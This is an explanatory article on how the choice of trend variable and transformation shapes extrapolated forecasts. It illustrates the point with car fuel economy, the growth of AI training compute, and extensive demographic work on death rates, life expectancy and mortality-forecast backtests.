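# How the Choice of Trend Variable Changes a Forecast: Mortality, Technology and AI

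## Why the same data can support very different forecasts

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. Demographers use it to project how long people will live, engineers to project what batteries will cost, and AI researchers to project how much computing power companies will put into their models. The forecaster must choose which quantity to extrapolate, and most subjects offer several. A demographer can describe mortality by the death rate at each age or by life expectancy, and an engineer can describe a car's fuel use by miles per gallon or gallons per mile. The chosen quantity is called the *trend variable*. Two people who have the same data and both assume that past trends will continue can make very different forecasts because they chose different trend variables.

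### Three forecasts for one car

Suppose a car model got 20 miles per gallon at the start of a decade and 30 at the end. How far will it travel on a gallon after one more decade, and after two?

The simplest answer adds 10 miles per gallon each time, which gives 40 and then 50.

Another forecaster notices that fuel economy grew by half and multiplies by 1.5 each decade, which gives 45 and then 67.5. A trend with a constant percentage change per year is called *log-linear*. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the trend becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, the slope of that line is close to the growth rate, as Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* explains. Here the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the slope is about 0.04 per year, and fuel economy actually grew 4.1% a year. A *transformation* is a rescaling, such as taking logarithms,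 that a forecaster applies before drawing the straight line.

A third forecaster uses gallons per 100 miles. The car's fuel use fell from 5 to 3.33 over the decade, a drop of 1.67. If it falls by the same amount in the next decade, it will reach 1.67 gallons per 100 miles, or 60 miles per gallon. Another decade of the same trend would bring fuel use to zero, or infinite miles per gallon.

| What the forecaster extends | After 10 more years | After 20 more years |
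|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon, in a straight line | 40 | 50 |
| Either unit, by a constant percentage | 45 | 67.5 |
| Gallons per 100 miles, in a straight line | 60 | infinite |

All three trend lines fit the two known points exactly. Extra measurements within the decade would hardly help to choose between them, because halfway through it the lines pass through 25, 24.5 and 24 miles per gallon, and a little noise in the data would hide the difference. But ten years after the decade ends, the forecasts differ by up to 20 miles per gallon.

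After a rise from 20 to 30 miles per gallon over the last decade, a forecast of 60 is bold, since it means a gain of 30 right after a gain of 10. In gallons per 100 miles, the same forecast repeats the last decade's change exactly. The choice of unit matters to car buyers too. Miles per gallon shows whether a driver can get home before refueling, as Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* points out, but fuel per mile determines how much the driver spends on fuel, and US fuel-economy labels now show both. Fuel per mile is therefore the number a buyer should look at, but that doesn't establish that it has the steadier trend, which is what a forecaster needs.

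### Why both lines cannot be straight

If one variable is a function of another, *y* = *f*(*x*), and *x* increases by a constant *b* each year, then *y* changes at the rate *b* · *f*′(*x*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. That rate is constant only if the slope is constant. So if *f* is curved and the variables are changing, they can't both change linearly over time.

For the car, *f*(*x*) = 100/*x* and the slope is −100/*x*². At 20 miles per gallon, gaining one mile per gallon each year saves fuel at a rate of 0.25 gallons per 100 miles per year. At 40, the same gain saves only 0.0625, so steady progress in miles per gallon means slowing progress in gallons per 100 miles.

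If a variable changes by a constant percentage, so does any power of it. When *y* = *c* · *x*ᵏ, log *y* = log *c* + *k* · log *x*, so a straight line in one logarithm gives a straight line in the other. A reciprocal is a power with *k* = −1, which is why the middle row of the table holds in either unit. But many variables are not related by a power. *The impact of the choice of life table statistics when forecasting mortality* (Bergeron-Boucher, Kjærgaard and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the logarithms of death rates fall in straight lines, the logarithms of the corresponding survival chances do not. Sometimes transforming only one of the variables nearly removes the mismatch between trends. For example, under the idealized Gompertz pattern, in which death rates rise exponentially with age, a steady percentage fall in death rates produces an almost straight rise in life expectancy.

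### When the cautious forecast is the radical one

Suppose the car had a longer history, and its fuel economy at ten-year intervals was 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. A careful forecaster who distrusts the last jump might expect the next decade to bring the average gain of the previous four, 5 miles per gallon, and so predict 35.

In gallons per 100 miles, the same history is 10, 8.33, 6.67, 5 and 3.33, a saving of 1.67 every decade. The forecast of 35 miles per gallon implies a saving of 0.48, so progress that had been steady for forty years would have to slow by more than 70% at once. Even a forecast of 40, which matches the best decade's gain in miles per gallon, halves the saving in gallons per 100 miles. The forecaster may still be right, because engines do run into physical limits. But a forecast of such a slowdown needs a reason, just as the forecast of 60 does, even if it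 is called conservative.

AI computing power, or *compute*, is a current example. It is roughly the number of AI chips in operation, weighted by how powerful they are. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the compute available to OpenAI grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock about tripled each year. A cautious person could extend either trend. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute, and that theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Some months later it passes 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change. Epoch AI calculates that for the companies to keep quadrupling their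 compute after absorbing the rest of the supply, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year.

### Variable, transformation, population

Disputes about forecasts often run together three separate decisions.

An *input variable* measures what goes into a process, and an *outcome variable* measures the result people care about. For AI, compute is an input. An outcome would be the tasks a system can finish, which the evaluation group METR measures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long each task takes a human expert. Even two measures of the same hardware can grow at different rates. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold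 in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

The transformation is the scale on which the forecaster draws the straight line. Often the variable's limits suggest one. Fuel use can't fall below zero, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale never gets there. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues forecast probabilities of death through the logarithm of the odds, which keeps them inside those bounds. Statisticians also have a family of transformations with a dial on it, the Box–Cox family, which Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, sets out:

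*w* = (*y*^λ − 1)/λ, or *w* = log *y* when λ = 0.

Setting λ to 1 leaves the data essentially unchanged, 0 takes logarithms and −1 takes the inverse, so the three car forecasts differ only in the value of λ. Values in between give intermediate forecasts. At λ = ½ the car reaches 42 and then 56 miles per gallon, and at λ = −½ it reaches 50 and then 99. Changing the variable can therefore have the same effect as transforming it. For example, a straight line in gallons per 100 miles gives the same forecast as a straight line in inverted miles per gallon. The two are not equivalent when one variable contains information that the other lacks. A full set of death rates determines life expectancy, but life expectancy alone is not enough to work out the death rate at each age.

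The scale of a graph also affects forecasts that people make by eye, without fitting a formula. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths, which then stood at 39,014 (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). Half saw an ordinary scale and half a logarithmic one, and everyone predicted the total a week later. The average prediction was 63,429 with the ordinary scale and 71,250 with the logarithmic one (Mother Jones, *Chart Trivia*, 2020), while the true figure was 54,256. The logarithmic group also did much worse on a simple question about which of two weeks had seen more deaths (41% correct, against 84%). Romano and colleagues mention a Canadian study that found no effect of scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment tested how the public reads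 graphs, so it gives statisticians no reason to avoid fitting trends to logarithms.

The population is the set of cases a forecaster measures, such as every car on the road or only the best new model each year. People who agree on the variable and the scale can still choose different populations without noticing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how fast *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to build an AI model, had been growing, and the estimate depended on which models Epoch counted.

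| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models (highly cited, record-setting, historic or widely used) | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | about 1,200× |
| Models among the ten largest when released | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | about 4,200× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | about 77,000× |

Epoch AI attributes the last row to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Once the largest had caught up, around mid-2020, their growth slowed to about 5× a year. The trend for a group that is catching up can be very straight and still end once the group has caught up.

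A forecast depends on which years the data cover as well as which cases they include. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Death rates and two kinds of life expectancy

Most of the long-run evidence on choosing a trend variable comes from demography, which has the longest records. The basic quantity in demography is the *age-specific death rate*, which is the number of deaths at a given age in a year divided by the person-years lived at that age. A population has one rate for every age, so demographers often condense these rates into a single number, life expectancy.

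*Period life expectancy* summarizes the death rates of a single calendar year and is not a prediction of how long anyone will live. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) describes the calculation with 1,000 imaginary infants. If the year's death rate for infants is 5 per 1,000, then 995 reach their first birthday. They then face the same year's death rate for one-year-olds, and so on up the ages until nobody is left. The average length of these imaginary lives is the period life expectancy.

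*Cohort life expectancy* is the average length of life of people born in a given year. It is usually higher than period life expectancy because death rates have tended to fall over those people's lifetimes. Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy* gives a period figure of 57 years and a cohort figure of 69 for one group of newborns. The cohort measure is closer to what people mean when they ask how long a child will live, but it is awkward to use as a trend variable. Demographers have to wait until nearly everyone in the group has died or, like the UK's statistics office, the ONS, fill in the missing years with projected death rates, which means the data already contain a forecast.

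### Testing a choice against the past

A forecaster can choose between trend variables with a *backtest*, which means hiding the later part of the record, fitting each candidate to the earlier part, and scoring the forecasts against what happened. A perfect score over one period doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast over a longer one. Suppose the forecaster hides the final value of 30 miles per gallon for the car with the long history. From the earlier values of 15 and 20, a straight line in miles per gallon predicts 25, a constant percentage increase predicts 26.7, and a straight line in gallons per 100 miles predicts exactly 30. But two decades after that, the line in gallons per 100 miles predicts that the car will use no fuel.

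Real backtests tend to be messier. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis started from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and found that growth of 4× or 5× a year lands close to the largest models of 2023. But Epoch AI had estimated those rates partly from models released after GPT-3, so the close match is more a description of past growth than a test of a forecast. Using only data up to June 2020, it found that training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest. Extended from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, those rates give about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, so the first forecast was less than half that estimate and the second was more than three times as large. By the release of Google's Gemini Ultra nine months later, the ratio between the two forecasts had grown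 from about nine to fifteen, and the true figure again lay between them.

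## Translating a forecast between death rates and life expectancy

A forecast of death rates is also a forecast of life expectancy. Adult death rates follow such a regular pattern that a forecaster can convert between the two with a single division. This makes it possible to check whether a prediction that seems modest in one variable is also modest in the other. The conversion fails where many people die young, and it has a strange consequence if death rates fall very fast.

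### Gompertz's law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's death rate rises by a constant percentage with each year of age. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, give the doubling time as about eight years. As a formula,

*μ*(*x*) = *a* · e^(*θx*),

where *μ*(*x*) is the death rate at age *x*, *a* sets the overall level and *θ* is the slope. If the rate doubles every eight years, then *θ* = ln 2 / 8 ≈ 0.087. For example, a population with a death rate of 1% at age 65 has a rate of 2% at 73, 4% at 81 and 8% at 89.

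The slope is similar in very different populations. *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's paper, describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates differed greatly earlier in life, but after age 40 they doubled with about every eight years of age in every population. For US men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates a slope of 0.085.

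The law doesn't cover children, whose death rates fall as they grow up. Demographers also disagree about whether it holds at extreme ages. Early studies suggested that death rates level off among the very old, but Gavrilov and Gavrilova attribute much of this to misreported ages. They compared US death records for people supposedly born in 1900 with censuses, birth certificates and other documents. The share of ages they couldn't confirm rose from 12% at age 100 to 35% at 109 and above, and in the confirmed records the death rate kept climbing. But Vaupel's 2010 review, *Biodemography of human ageing*, reports that people with validated ages of 110 to 114 have a constant 50% chance of dying each year. So few people live that long that the answer hardly affects a whole population's life expectancy.

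### From falling death rates to added years

Suppose death rates halve at every adult age. The 1% rate moves from age 65 to 73, and the 2% rate moves from 73 to 81. Halving the rates is therefore the same as moving the schedule up by eight years of age. If death rates fall by 2% a year, they take about 35 years to halve, so the schedule moves by 8/35, or about 0.23, years of age per calendar year.

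The same argument works for any pace of decline. Let *ρ* be the *rate of mortality improvement*, the percentage by which death rates fall each year. After *t* years the death rate at age *x* is

*a* · e^(*θx* − *ρt*) = *a* · e^(*θ*(*x* − (*ρ*/*θ*)*t*)).

The right-hand side is the original death rate at an age (*ρ*/*θ*)*t* years younger. So each year, people of a given age have the death rate that people *ρ*/*θ* years younger had the year before, and life expectancy at birth rises by about *ρ*/*θ* years.

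The demographer James Vaupel derived this result in the 1980s. His 1985 paper, *How Change in Age-Specific Mortality Affects Life Expectancy*, simulated 300 years in which death rates fell by 1% a year. Life expectancy rose by about 12.5 years per century with a slope *θ* of 0.08 and by 8.4 with a slope of 0.12. Slopes in developed countries were roughly between these two values. Dividing *ρ* by *θ* gives 12.5 and 8.3 years per century. The abstract of Vaupel's 1986 article of the same title puts the gain at perhaps a decade per century.

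Actual death rates have moved in much this way. In 2016 a 70-year-old French woman had the same chance of dying within a year as a 59-year-old had in 1966. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, made the same comparison for both sexes in France, Japan, Sweden and the United States, at ages from 50 to 90. On average, the schedule of death rates had moved to older ages by about ten years in fifty, or 0.2 years per year. This corresponds to a fall in death rates of 0.2 × 0.087, or 1.7% a year. For Swedish women, however, the shift was eight years at age 50 and only five at age 90.

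### Life expectancy at a given age

Many forecasts concern people who have already reached some age, such as new pensioners. Their life expectancy rises more slowly than *ρ*/*θ*. Some people die between 64 and 65, so a 65-year-old who now has the death rates of a 64-year-old gains less than a full year of expected life.

To find the size of this effect, let *e*(*x*) be the average number of years that people aged *x* have left. Over a short interval d*x*, a fraction *μ* d*x* of them die and the rest live through it, so

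*e*(*x*) = d*x* + (1 − *μ* d*x*) · *e*(*x* + d*x*).

Rearranging this shows that *e* changes with age at the rate *μe* − 1. Moving the schedule by *ρ*/*θ* years has the same effect on *e* as making everyone that much younger, so at a fixed age

yearly gain in life expectancy = (*ρ*/*θ*)(1 − *μe*).

If few people die in childhood, *μ* at birth is tiny and the correction is negligible. If the death rate is 1% at age 65 and doubles with every eight years of age, 65-year-olds have 21.9 years left on average, so *μe* is 0.22 and they get 78% of the full gain. At 81 the death rate is 4% and people have 11.2 years left, so they get 55%. The table applies this to three rates of decline, with all gains in years of life expectancy per decade.

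| Yearly fall in death rates (*ρ*) | At birth | At 65 | At 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Vaupel's 2010 review allows a rough check against real data. Halving the death rates of Swedish women after age 50 would raise their expected age at death from 84 to 90, a gain of six years. The idealized schedule gives a gain of a little over seven, which suggests that the slope for these women is steeper than 0.087, perhaps 0.11.

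### Reading a forecast backwards

Life expectancy at birth in the leading countries has long risen by about 0.25 years per year. With a slope of 0.087, death rates have to fall by 0.25 × 0.087 = 2.2% a year to sustain that rise. For life expectancy at 65 to rise as fast, they would have to fall by 2.8% a year, and for life expectancy at 81, by 3.9%. With a slope of 0.08, the decline needed for the same gain at birth is 2% a year, and with a slope of 0.12 it is 3%.

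Some populations have achieved such declines. Missov and Lenart (2011), in *Linking period and cohort life-expectancy linear increases in Gompertz proportional hazards models*, found an average fall of 2.7% a year in Japan between 1960 and 2008, across ages 30 to 95. Death rates have fallen much more slowly in other populations. In Vaupel's 1985 figures, the death rates of Swedish men aged 65 to 85 fell by 0.1% a year from 1970 to 1982, while those of women the same ages fell by 1.8%.

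This reverse calculation is useful for judging forecasts that seem cautious. Suppose an official projection has life expectancy rising from 83 to 85 over the next 25 years. That gain of 0.08 years per year implies that death rates fall by about 0.7% a year. If they have been falling by 2% a year, the projection implies that the decline will slow by almost two thirds. A forecast that life expectancy will level off implies that death rates will stop falling, at least at the ages when most people die.

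Translating between the two measures also shows when a forecast assumes acceleration. An annual gain of 0.25 years on a life expectancy of 83 is growth of 0.3%. If a forecaster extends that percentage instead of the absolute gain, life expectancy reaches 100 in about sixty years. By then it is rising by 0.3 years per year, and death rates have to fall by 2.6% a year to sustain that gain.

All of this assumes that the slope stays the same, but it may change. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, a comparison of human populations, shows that those with low initial death rates tend to have steeper slopes, so death rates converge across populations at advanced ages. If the slope steepens as death rates fall, the oldest people benefit less than the formula assumes.

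A forecast that starts from medical progress must also convert deaths prevented into changes in death rates, because preventing 1% of deaths doesn't always lower later death rates by 1%. People who survive a heart attack may remain at higher risk of death than others their age. In Vaupel's 1985 example, 50-year-olds who are saved from a fatal heart attack but then face five times the normal death rate live another 18 years on average, instead of the usual 30.7. If everyone saved from death had only half the normal remaining life, preventing 1% of deaths would add half as much to life expectancy as the standard calculation implies.

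### When many people die young

The *ρ*/*θ* rule works when nearly all deaths follow Gompertz's law. It gives the wrong answer for the nineteenth century, when a large share of deaths were among children.

A more general calculation shows why. A 1% fall in the death rate at some age adds years of life equal to 1% of the deaths at that age, multiplied by the average years of life remaining at that age. Vaupel applied this to Swedish death rates from 1982. Of 100,000 girls born, 13 would die between their tenth and eleventh birthdays, losing about 900 years of life in total. More than 3,600 would die at age 80, losing 7.7 years each, or 28,000 in total. A 1% fall in the death rate at 80 would therefore have added about thirty times as many years of life as a 1% fall at 10.

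Infant deaths once made up a much larger share of all deaths. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 babies die and that survivors live about 60 years on average. A 1% fall in infant mortality saves two babies and adds 120 years of life, or 0.12 years per birth. Once infant deaths are down to 4 per 1,000, a 1% fall adds only about 0.003 years per birth, even if survivors now live to 80. So if every death rate falls by a constant percentage each year, life expectancy rises quickly at first, then more slowly as there are fewer child deaths left to prevent.

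The demographer Ronald Lee demonstrated this with Swedish records. He calculated the average yearly rate at which the death rate at each age fell between 1861 and 1961, then simulated 200 years in which each death rate fell from its 1861 level at its own constant rate. Simulated life expectancy necessarily matched the real figure in 1961, but it rose to that point along a strongly curved path, with gains that slowed over time. It was close to a straight line only in the last fifty years of the simulation, as Vaupel's result predicts once few people die young.

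The highest national life expectancy in the world has risen in a nearly straight line since 1840. Lee concluded that constant rates of decline in death rates could not have produced that line, and pointed to the death rates of older people, which began to fall faster at about the time that few young deaths were left to prevent. Vaupel's 1985 figures show this change for Swedish women.

| Period | Yearly fall in death rates, ages 5–25 | Yearly fall in death rates, ages 65–85 |
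|---|---|---|
| 1870–1910 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1910–1950 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 1950–1970 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 1970–1982 | 4.3% | 1.8% |

For a forecaster in 1900, a straight line in life expectancy and a steady percentage fall in every death rate were very different predictions. In rich countries today they are much closer, because few deaths remain at young ages. The end of the earlier gains at those ages still affects forecasts for people already alive. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, expect cohort life expectancy to rise much more slowly for people born between 1939 and 2000 than it did for earlier generations. They link more than half of the slowdown to trends in mortality under age 5.

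The rule also depends on falling death rates at the oldest ages. When Vaupel assumed that death rates fell 1% a year before age 85 and not at all after it, life expectancy showed signs of leveling off, though well above 85. When he assumed a decline of half a percent a year after 85, life expectancy rose into the 90s. Vaupel and colleagues found little change in death rates after age 100, and concluded that life expectancy will not reach 100 unless medicine can substantially reduce deaths among centenarians.

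### Escape velocity

Getting a year older raises a person's death rate by *θ* along the Gompertz curve, while a year of progress lowers it by *ρ*. As Missov and Lenart show, the person's death rate therefore rises with age at the rate *θ* − *ρ*.

They give the example of a baby born in 2010 in a country where period life expectancy is 80 and rises by 0.25 years a year. At 80, in 2090, this person will have the death rate that a 60-year-old had in 2010. Cohort life expectancy for babies born in 2010 is about 104, and it rises by a third of a year with each later birth year.

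If *ρ* is larger than *θ*, a person's death rate falls as they age. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls this threshold "actuarial escape velocity". *Escape Velocity* (de Grey 2004) compares it to jumping off a cliff wearing a jet pack, where weak thrust delays the impact but strong enough thrust carries the jumper away from the ground. De Grey puts the threshold at a decline in death rates of about 10% a year, because death rates rise by roughly 10% with each year of age. If death rates double with every eight years of age, the threshold is 8.7%.

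The next table follows people who are 65 now and have a death rate of 1%. It assumes that death rates at all ages fall at the stated pace for the rest of their lives.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly gain in period life expectancy | Time for a person's own death rate to double | Average years left at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 years | 22 |
| 2.2% | 0.25 years | 11 years | 26 |
| 4.3% | 0.5 years | 16 years | 32 |
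| 6.5% | 0.75 years | 32 years | 45 |
| 8.7% | 1 year | never | 100 |
| 10% | 1.15 years | never; it halves every 52 years | unlimited |

The same future looks very different depending on the variable. On a logarithmic scale, death rates fall in a straight line in every row, and only the steepness changes. Period life expectancy also rises in a straight line, even in the last row, where it gains a little over a year each year. But cohort life expectancy goes from 100 to infinity between the last two rows, because in the last row the death rate falls fast enough that some people never die. They make up 47% of today's 65-year-olds, 83% of 49-year-olds and only 5% of 81-year-olds.

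This sharp dependence on age underlies a claim by de Grey. He wrote that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

To reach the threshold, death rates would have to fall four times as fast as they do when life expectancy rises by 0.25 years per year. This multiple doesn't depend on the slope, because the threshold is always a gain of one year per year. The required decline in death rates is finite, and four times as fast as one that has already occurred, so the fact that cohort life expectancy becomes infinite doesn't show that escape velocity is impossible.

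But that is no evidence that people can achieve it either. Quadrupling the annual rate of decline has a much larger effect once it compounds. After fifty years of decline at 2.2% a year, death rates are about a third of their starting level, and an 81-year-old has about the same death rate as a 68-year-old today. After fifty years at 8.7%, death rates are about one seventy-sixth of their starting level, and an 81-year-old has the death rate of a 31-year-old today.

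Past declines in death rates are also far below the escape velocity threshold at the ages that matter. In Vaupel's 1985 figures for Sweden and the United States, the fastest decline at any age was 5.5% a year, among American girls and young women from 1920 to 1950. At ages 65 to 85, the fastest was 2.7% a year, among American women in the 1970s. Escape velocity would need more than three times that pace, sustained indefinitely at every age, including past 100. The fact that this gap is finite is little evidence that it can be closed, since the car in the previous section was only two decades of ordinary progress away from using no fuel.

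The case for escape velocity has to come from biology. De Grey lists seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage that build up with age and proposes therapies to repair each. He argues that a first generation of treatments that extended healthy life by 30% would give people about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop the next generation. In 2004 he thought effective treatments for humans were at least 25 years away and might take 100.

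Researchers could also try to lower the slope, *θ*, by slowing aging itself, which would lengthen life much more than lowering death rates by the same proportion. Vaupel calculated in a 2010 review that halving the rate of aging after 50 would raise Swedish women's expected age at death from 84 to 118, while halving their death rates would raise it to 90. Halving the rate of aging would also halve the escape-velocity threshold, to 4.3% a year. But Vaupel found no sign that aging had slowed. Over much of the twentieth century, death rates rose somewhat faster with age than before, and people lived longer because they reached old age in better health.

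## Extrapolating five measures of mortality from the same data

When few people die young, a steady percentage fall in death rates raises life expectancy by about the same amount every year. Even so, a forecast that extends the trend in death rates can end up years apart from one that extends the trend in life expectancy. In 2019 Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues measured the difference by applying nearly the same method to five measures of mortality. They used records from 1960 to 2014 for women and men in 18 populations: Japan, Australia, the United States and 14 western European countries, with Germany split into East and West. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, two of Bergeron-Boucher's three co-authors, had argued in 2002 for extending life expectancy.

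### Five descriptions of the same deaths

All five measures come from a *life table*, which shows the calculation of period life expectancy age by age, here for 100,000 imaginary newborns. In the 2024 table for US men, from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 98,783 of the newborns reach their 20th birthday, and 102 of them die before their 21st. The group lives 98,732 person-years between those birthdays.

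The *death rate* at age 20 is 102 divided by 98,732. The *probability of death* is 102 divided by 98,783, which is almost the same. The two differ noticeably only at ages when a large share of people die within the year. *Survival* to age 20 is 98.8%. The *distribution of deaths* is the number of the 100,000 who die at each age, which is 102 at age 20. *Life expectancy* at birth is 76.5 years for these men.

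### The Lee–Carter model

In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published what became the standard way to extend death rates. The Lee–Carter model describes a whole table of death rates, by age and year, with

log *m*(*x*, *t*) = *α*(*x*) + *β*(*x*) · *κ*(*t*).

Here *m*(*x*, *t*) is the death rate at age *x* in year *t*, and *α*(*x*) is the average of its logarithm over the period. The index *κ*(*t*) tracks the general level of mortality with one number per year, and *β*(*x*) is how strongly mortality at age *x* responds to changes in the index. A standard matrix technique finds the *β* and *κ* that reproduce as much of the variation in the table as possible. The forecaster then extends only *κ*, in a straight line.

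Suppose *κ* falls by 1 each year, and *β* is 0.03 at age 10 and 0.01 at age 80. Death rates then fall by about 3% a year among 10-year-olds and 1% among 80-year-olds, and the forecast keeps both percentages constant. But the decline in death rates at older ages has sped up over time, so the model tends to underestimate future declines. Lee and Timothy Miller checked how much this matters for the United States by making forecasts from successive starting years, beginning with 1945. Their forecasts of life expectancy in 1998 were usually too low but never missed by more than two years, according to *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (Waldron, 2005).

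### What each straight line implies

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues transformed each of the four measures that vary by age in a way suited to it, then applied the Lee–Carter decomposition. They fitted a straight line to life expectancy.

| Measure | Transformation | What stays constant | Rate of mortality improvement (*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates | Logarithm | Yearly percentage fall at each age | Constant |
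| Probabilities of death | Log odds | Yearly percentage fall in the odds of dying at each age | Rises slightly, toward a ceiling |
| Survival | Log odds | Yearly percentage fall in the odds of dying before each age | Rises |
| Distribution of deaths | Logarithm of each age's share, relative to the geometric mean of all the shares | Yearly percentage change in the ratio of deaths at any two ages | Rises, with no ceiling |
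| Life expectancy | None | Years gained per year | The line gives no figure by age |

Extrapolating death rates keeps *ρ* constant at each age, but *ρ* is lower at old ages than at young ones. As people live longer, a growing share of deaths occurs at the ages where progress is slowest, so life expectancy gains shrink. This slowdown follows from the method and doesn't require assuming a biological limit.

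Extrapolating probabilities of death gives nearly the same forecast as extrapolating the odds. If the odds of dying within a year fall by a constant percentage *b*, the probability *q* falls by *b* · (1 − *q*). At age 60, *q* is around 1%, so the difference is negligible. It matters only for the very old.

Survival behaves differently. Let *O* be the odds of dying before age *x*, so that the share who reach that age is *S* = 1/(1 + *O*). The death rate at age *x* is *O*′/(1 + *O*), where *O*′ is the slope of the odds with age. Suppose for simplicity that the odds fall by the same percentage *b* each year at every age. The numerator then falls by *b*, while the denominator falls by only *b* · *O*/(1 + *O*). Subtracting the second from the first gives

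*ρ*(*x*) = *b* · *S*(*x*).

The death rate at each age therefore falls at a speed proportional to the share of people who live to that age. In the US life table for women, 51% reach 85. If *b* is 2%, the death rate at 85 falls by 1% a year. After 54 years, 75% reach 85 and the death rate at that age is falling by 1.5% a year. A straight-line trend in survival thus implies that old-age mortality falls at an accelerating rate.

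Extrapolating the distribution of deaths also implies that mortality falls faster over time. The total stays at 100,000, so each death prevented at 60 moves to a later age. Suppose 20% of deaths occur before 65, 50% between 65 and 84, and 30% later. Each decade, the first share is multiplied by 0.8 and the last by 1.25, and then all three are rescaled to sum to 100%. The shares become about 15%, 48% and 36% after one decade and 12%, 46% and 43% after two. The chance that a 65-year-old dies before 85 falls from 62.5% to 57.1% and then to 51.6%, a relative fall of 8.6% in the first decade and 9.7% in the second, even though the multipliers stay the same.

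### Forecasts to 2040

The table gives forecast gains in life expectancy at birth, in years. In each cell the first number covers 2015–2025 and the second 2025–2035.

| Population | Death rates | Survival | Distribution of deaths | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese women | 2.09, 1.88 | 3.49, 3.86 | 3.42, 3.06 | 3.01, 3.01 |
| Portuguese women | 1.62, 1.45 | 2.23, 2.18 | 2.14, 2.02 | 3.23, 3.23 |
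| US women | 1.20, 1.12 | 1.42, 1.40 | 1.50, 1.49 | 1.51, 1.51 |
| Danish men | 1.16, 1.09 | 1.28, 1.27 | 1.30, 1.32 | 1.42, 1.42 |

In all 18 populations and for both sexes, extrapolating death rates and probabilities of death gave the smallest gains, and those gains shrank from one decade to the next. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues argue that this will happen in any population with falling mortality, because it results from the variable and its transformation.

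Under the rule that life expectancy rises by *ρ*/*θ* a year, the three forecasts for Japanese women imply that death rates will fall by about 1.8% a year if we extrapolate death rates, 2.6% if we extrapolate life expectancy, and 3.0% if we extrapolate survival. Missov and Lenart estimate that death rates in Japan fell by 2.7% a year in the past. For Japan, the standard method of extrapolating death rates therefore implies that progress will slow by about a third, while a straight line in life expectancy roughly continues the past trend.

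By 2040 the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 0.8 years for Danish men and by 6.1 years for Portuguese women. Life expectancy in Portugal rose quickly over the period, and the straight-line forecast continues that pace indefinitely. Differences in the projected gains explain only about four of the 6.1 years. The forecasts must already differ by the rest when they begin, because a line fitted to half a century of data does not have to pass through the latest observation.

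### The backtest

To see which measure would have worked best, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues withheld the last 5 to 25 years of data. For a 15-year test, they fitted each model to 1960–1999 and scored its forecasts of life expectancy for 2000–2014. For the eight countries with long enough records, all European, they repeated the tests with data from 1900 and forecasts of up to 50 years. The table shows the average error in years, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

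| Measure | Women, data from 1960 | Men, data from 1960 | Women, data from 1900 | Men, data from 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates | 0.52 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| Probabilities of death | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| Survival | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Distribution of deaths | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Life expectancy | 0.67 | 0.92 | 3.23 | 1.81 |

In the main test, extrapolating death rates gave smaller errors than extrapolating life expectancy for women in 11 of the 18 populations. For men, extrapolating life expectancy gave smaller errors in every population except Japan. In Switzerland, for example, the error for women was 0.21 years with death rates and 0.58 with life expectancy, while for men it was 1.20 with death rates and 0.78 with life expectancy.

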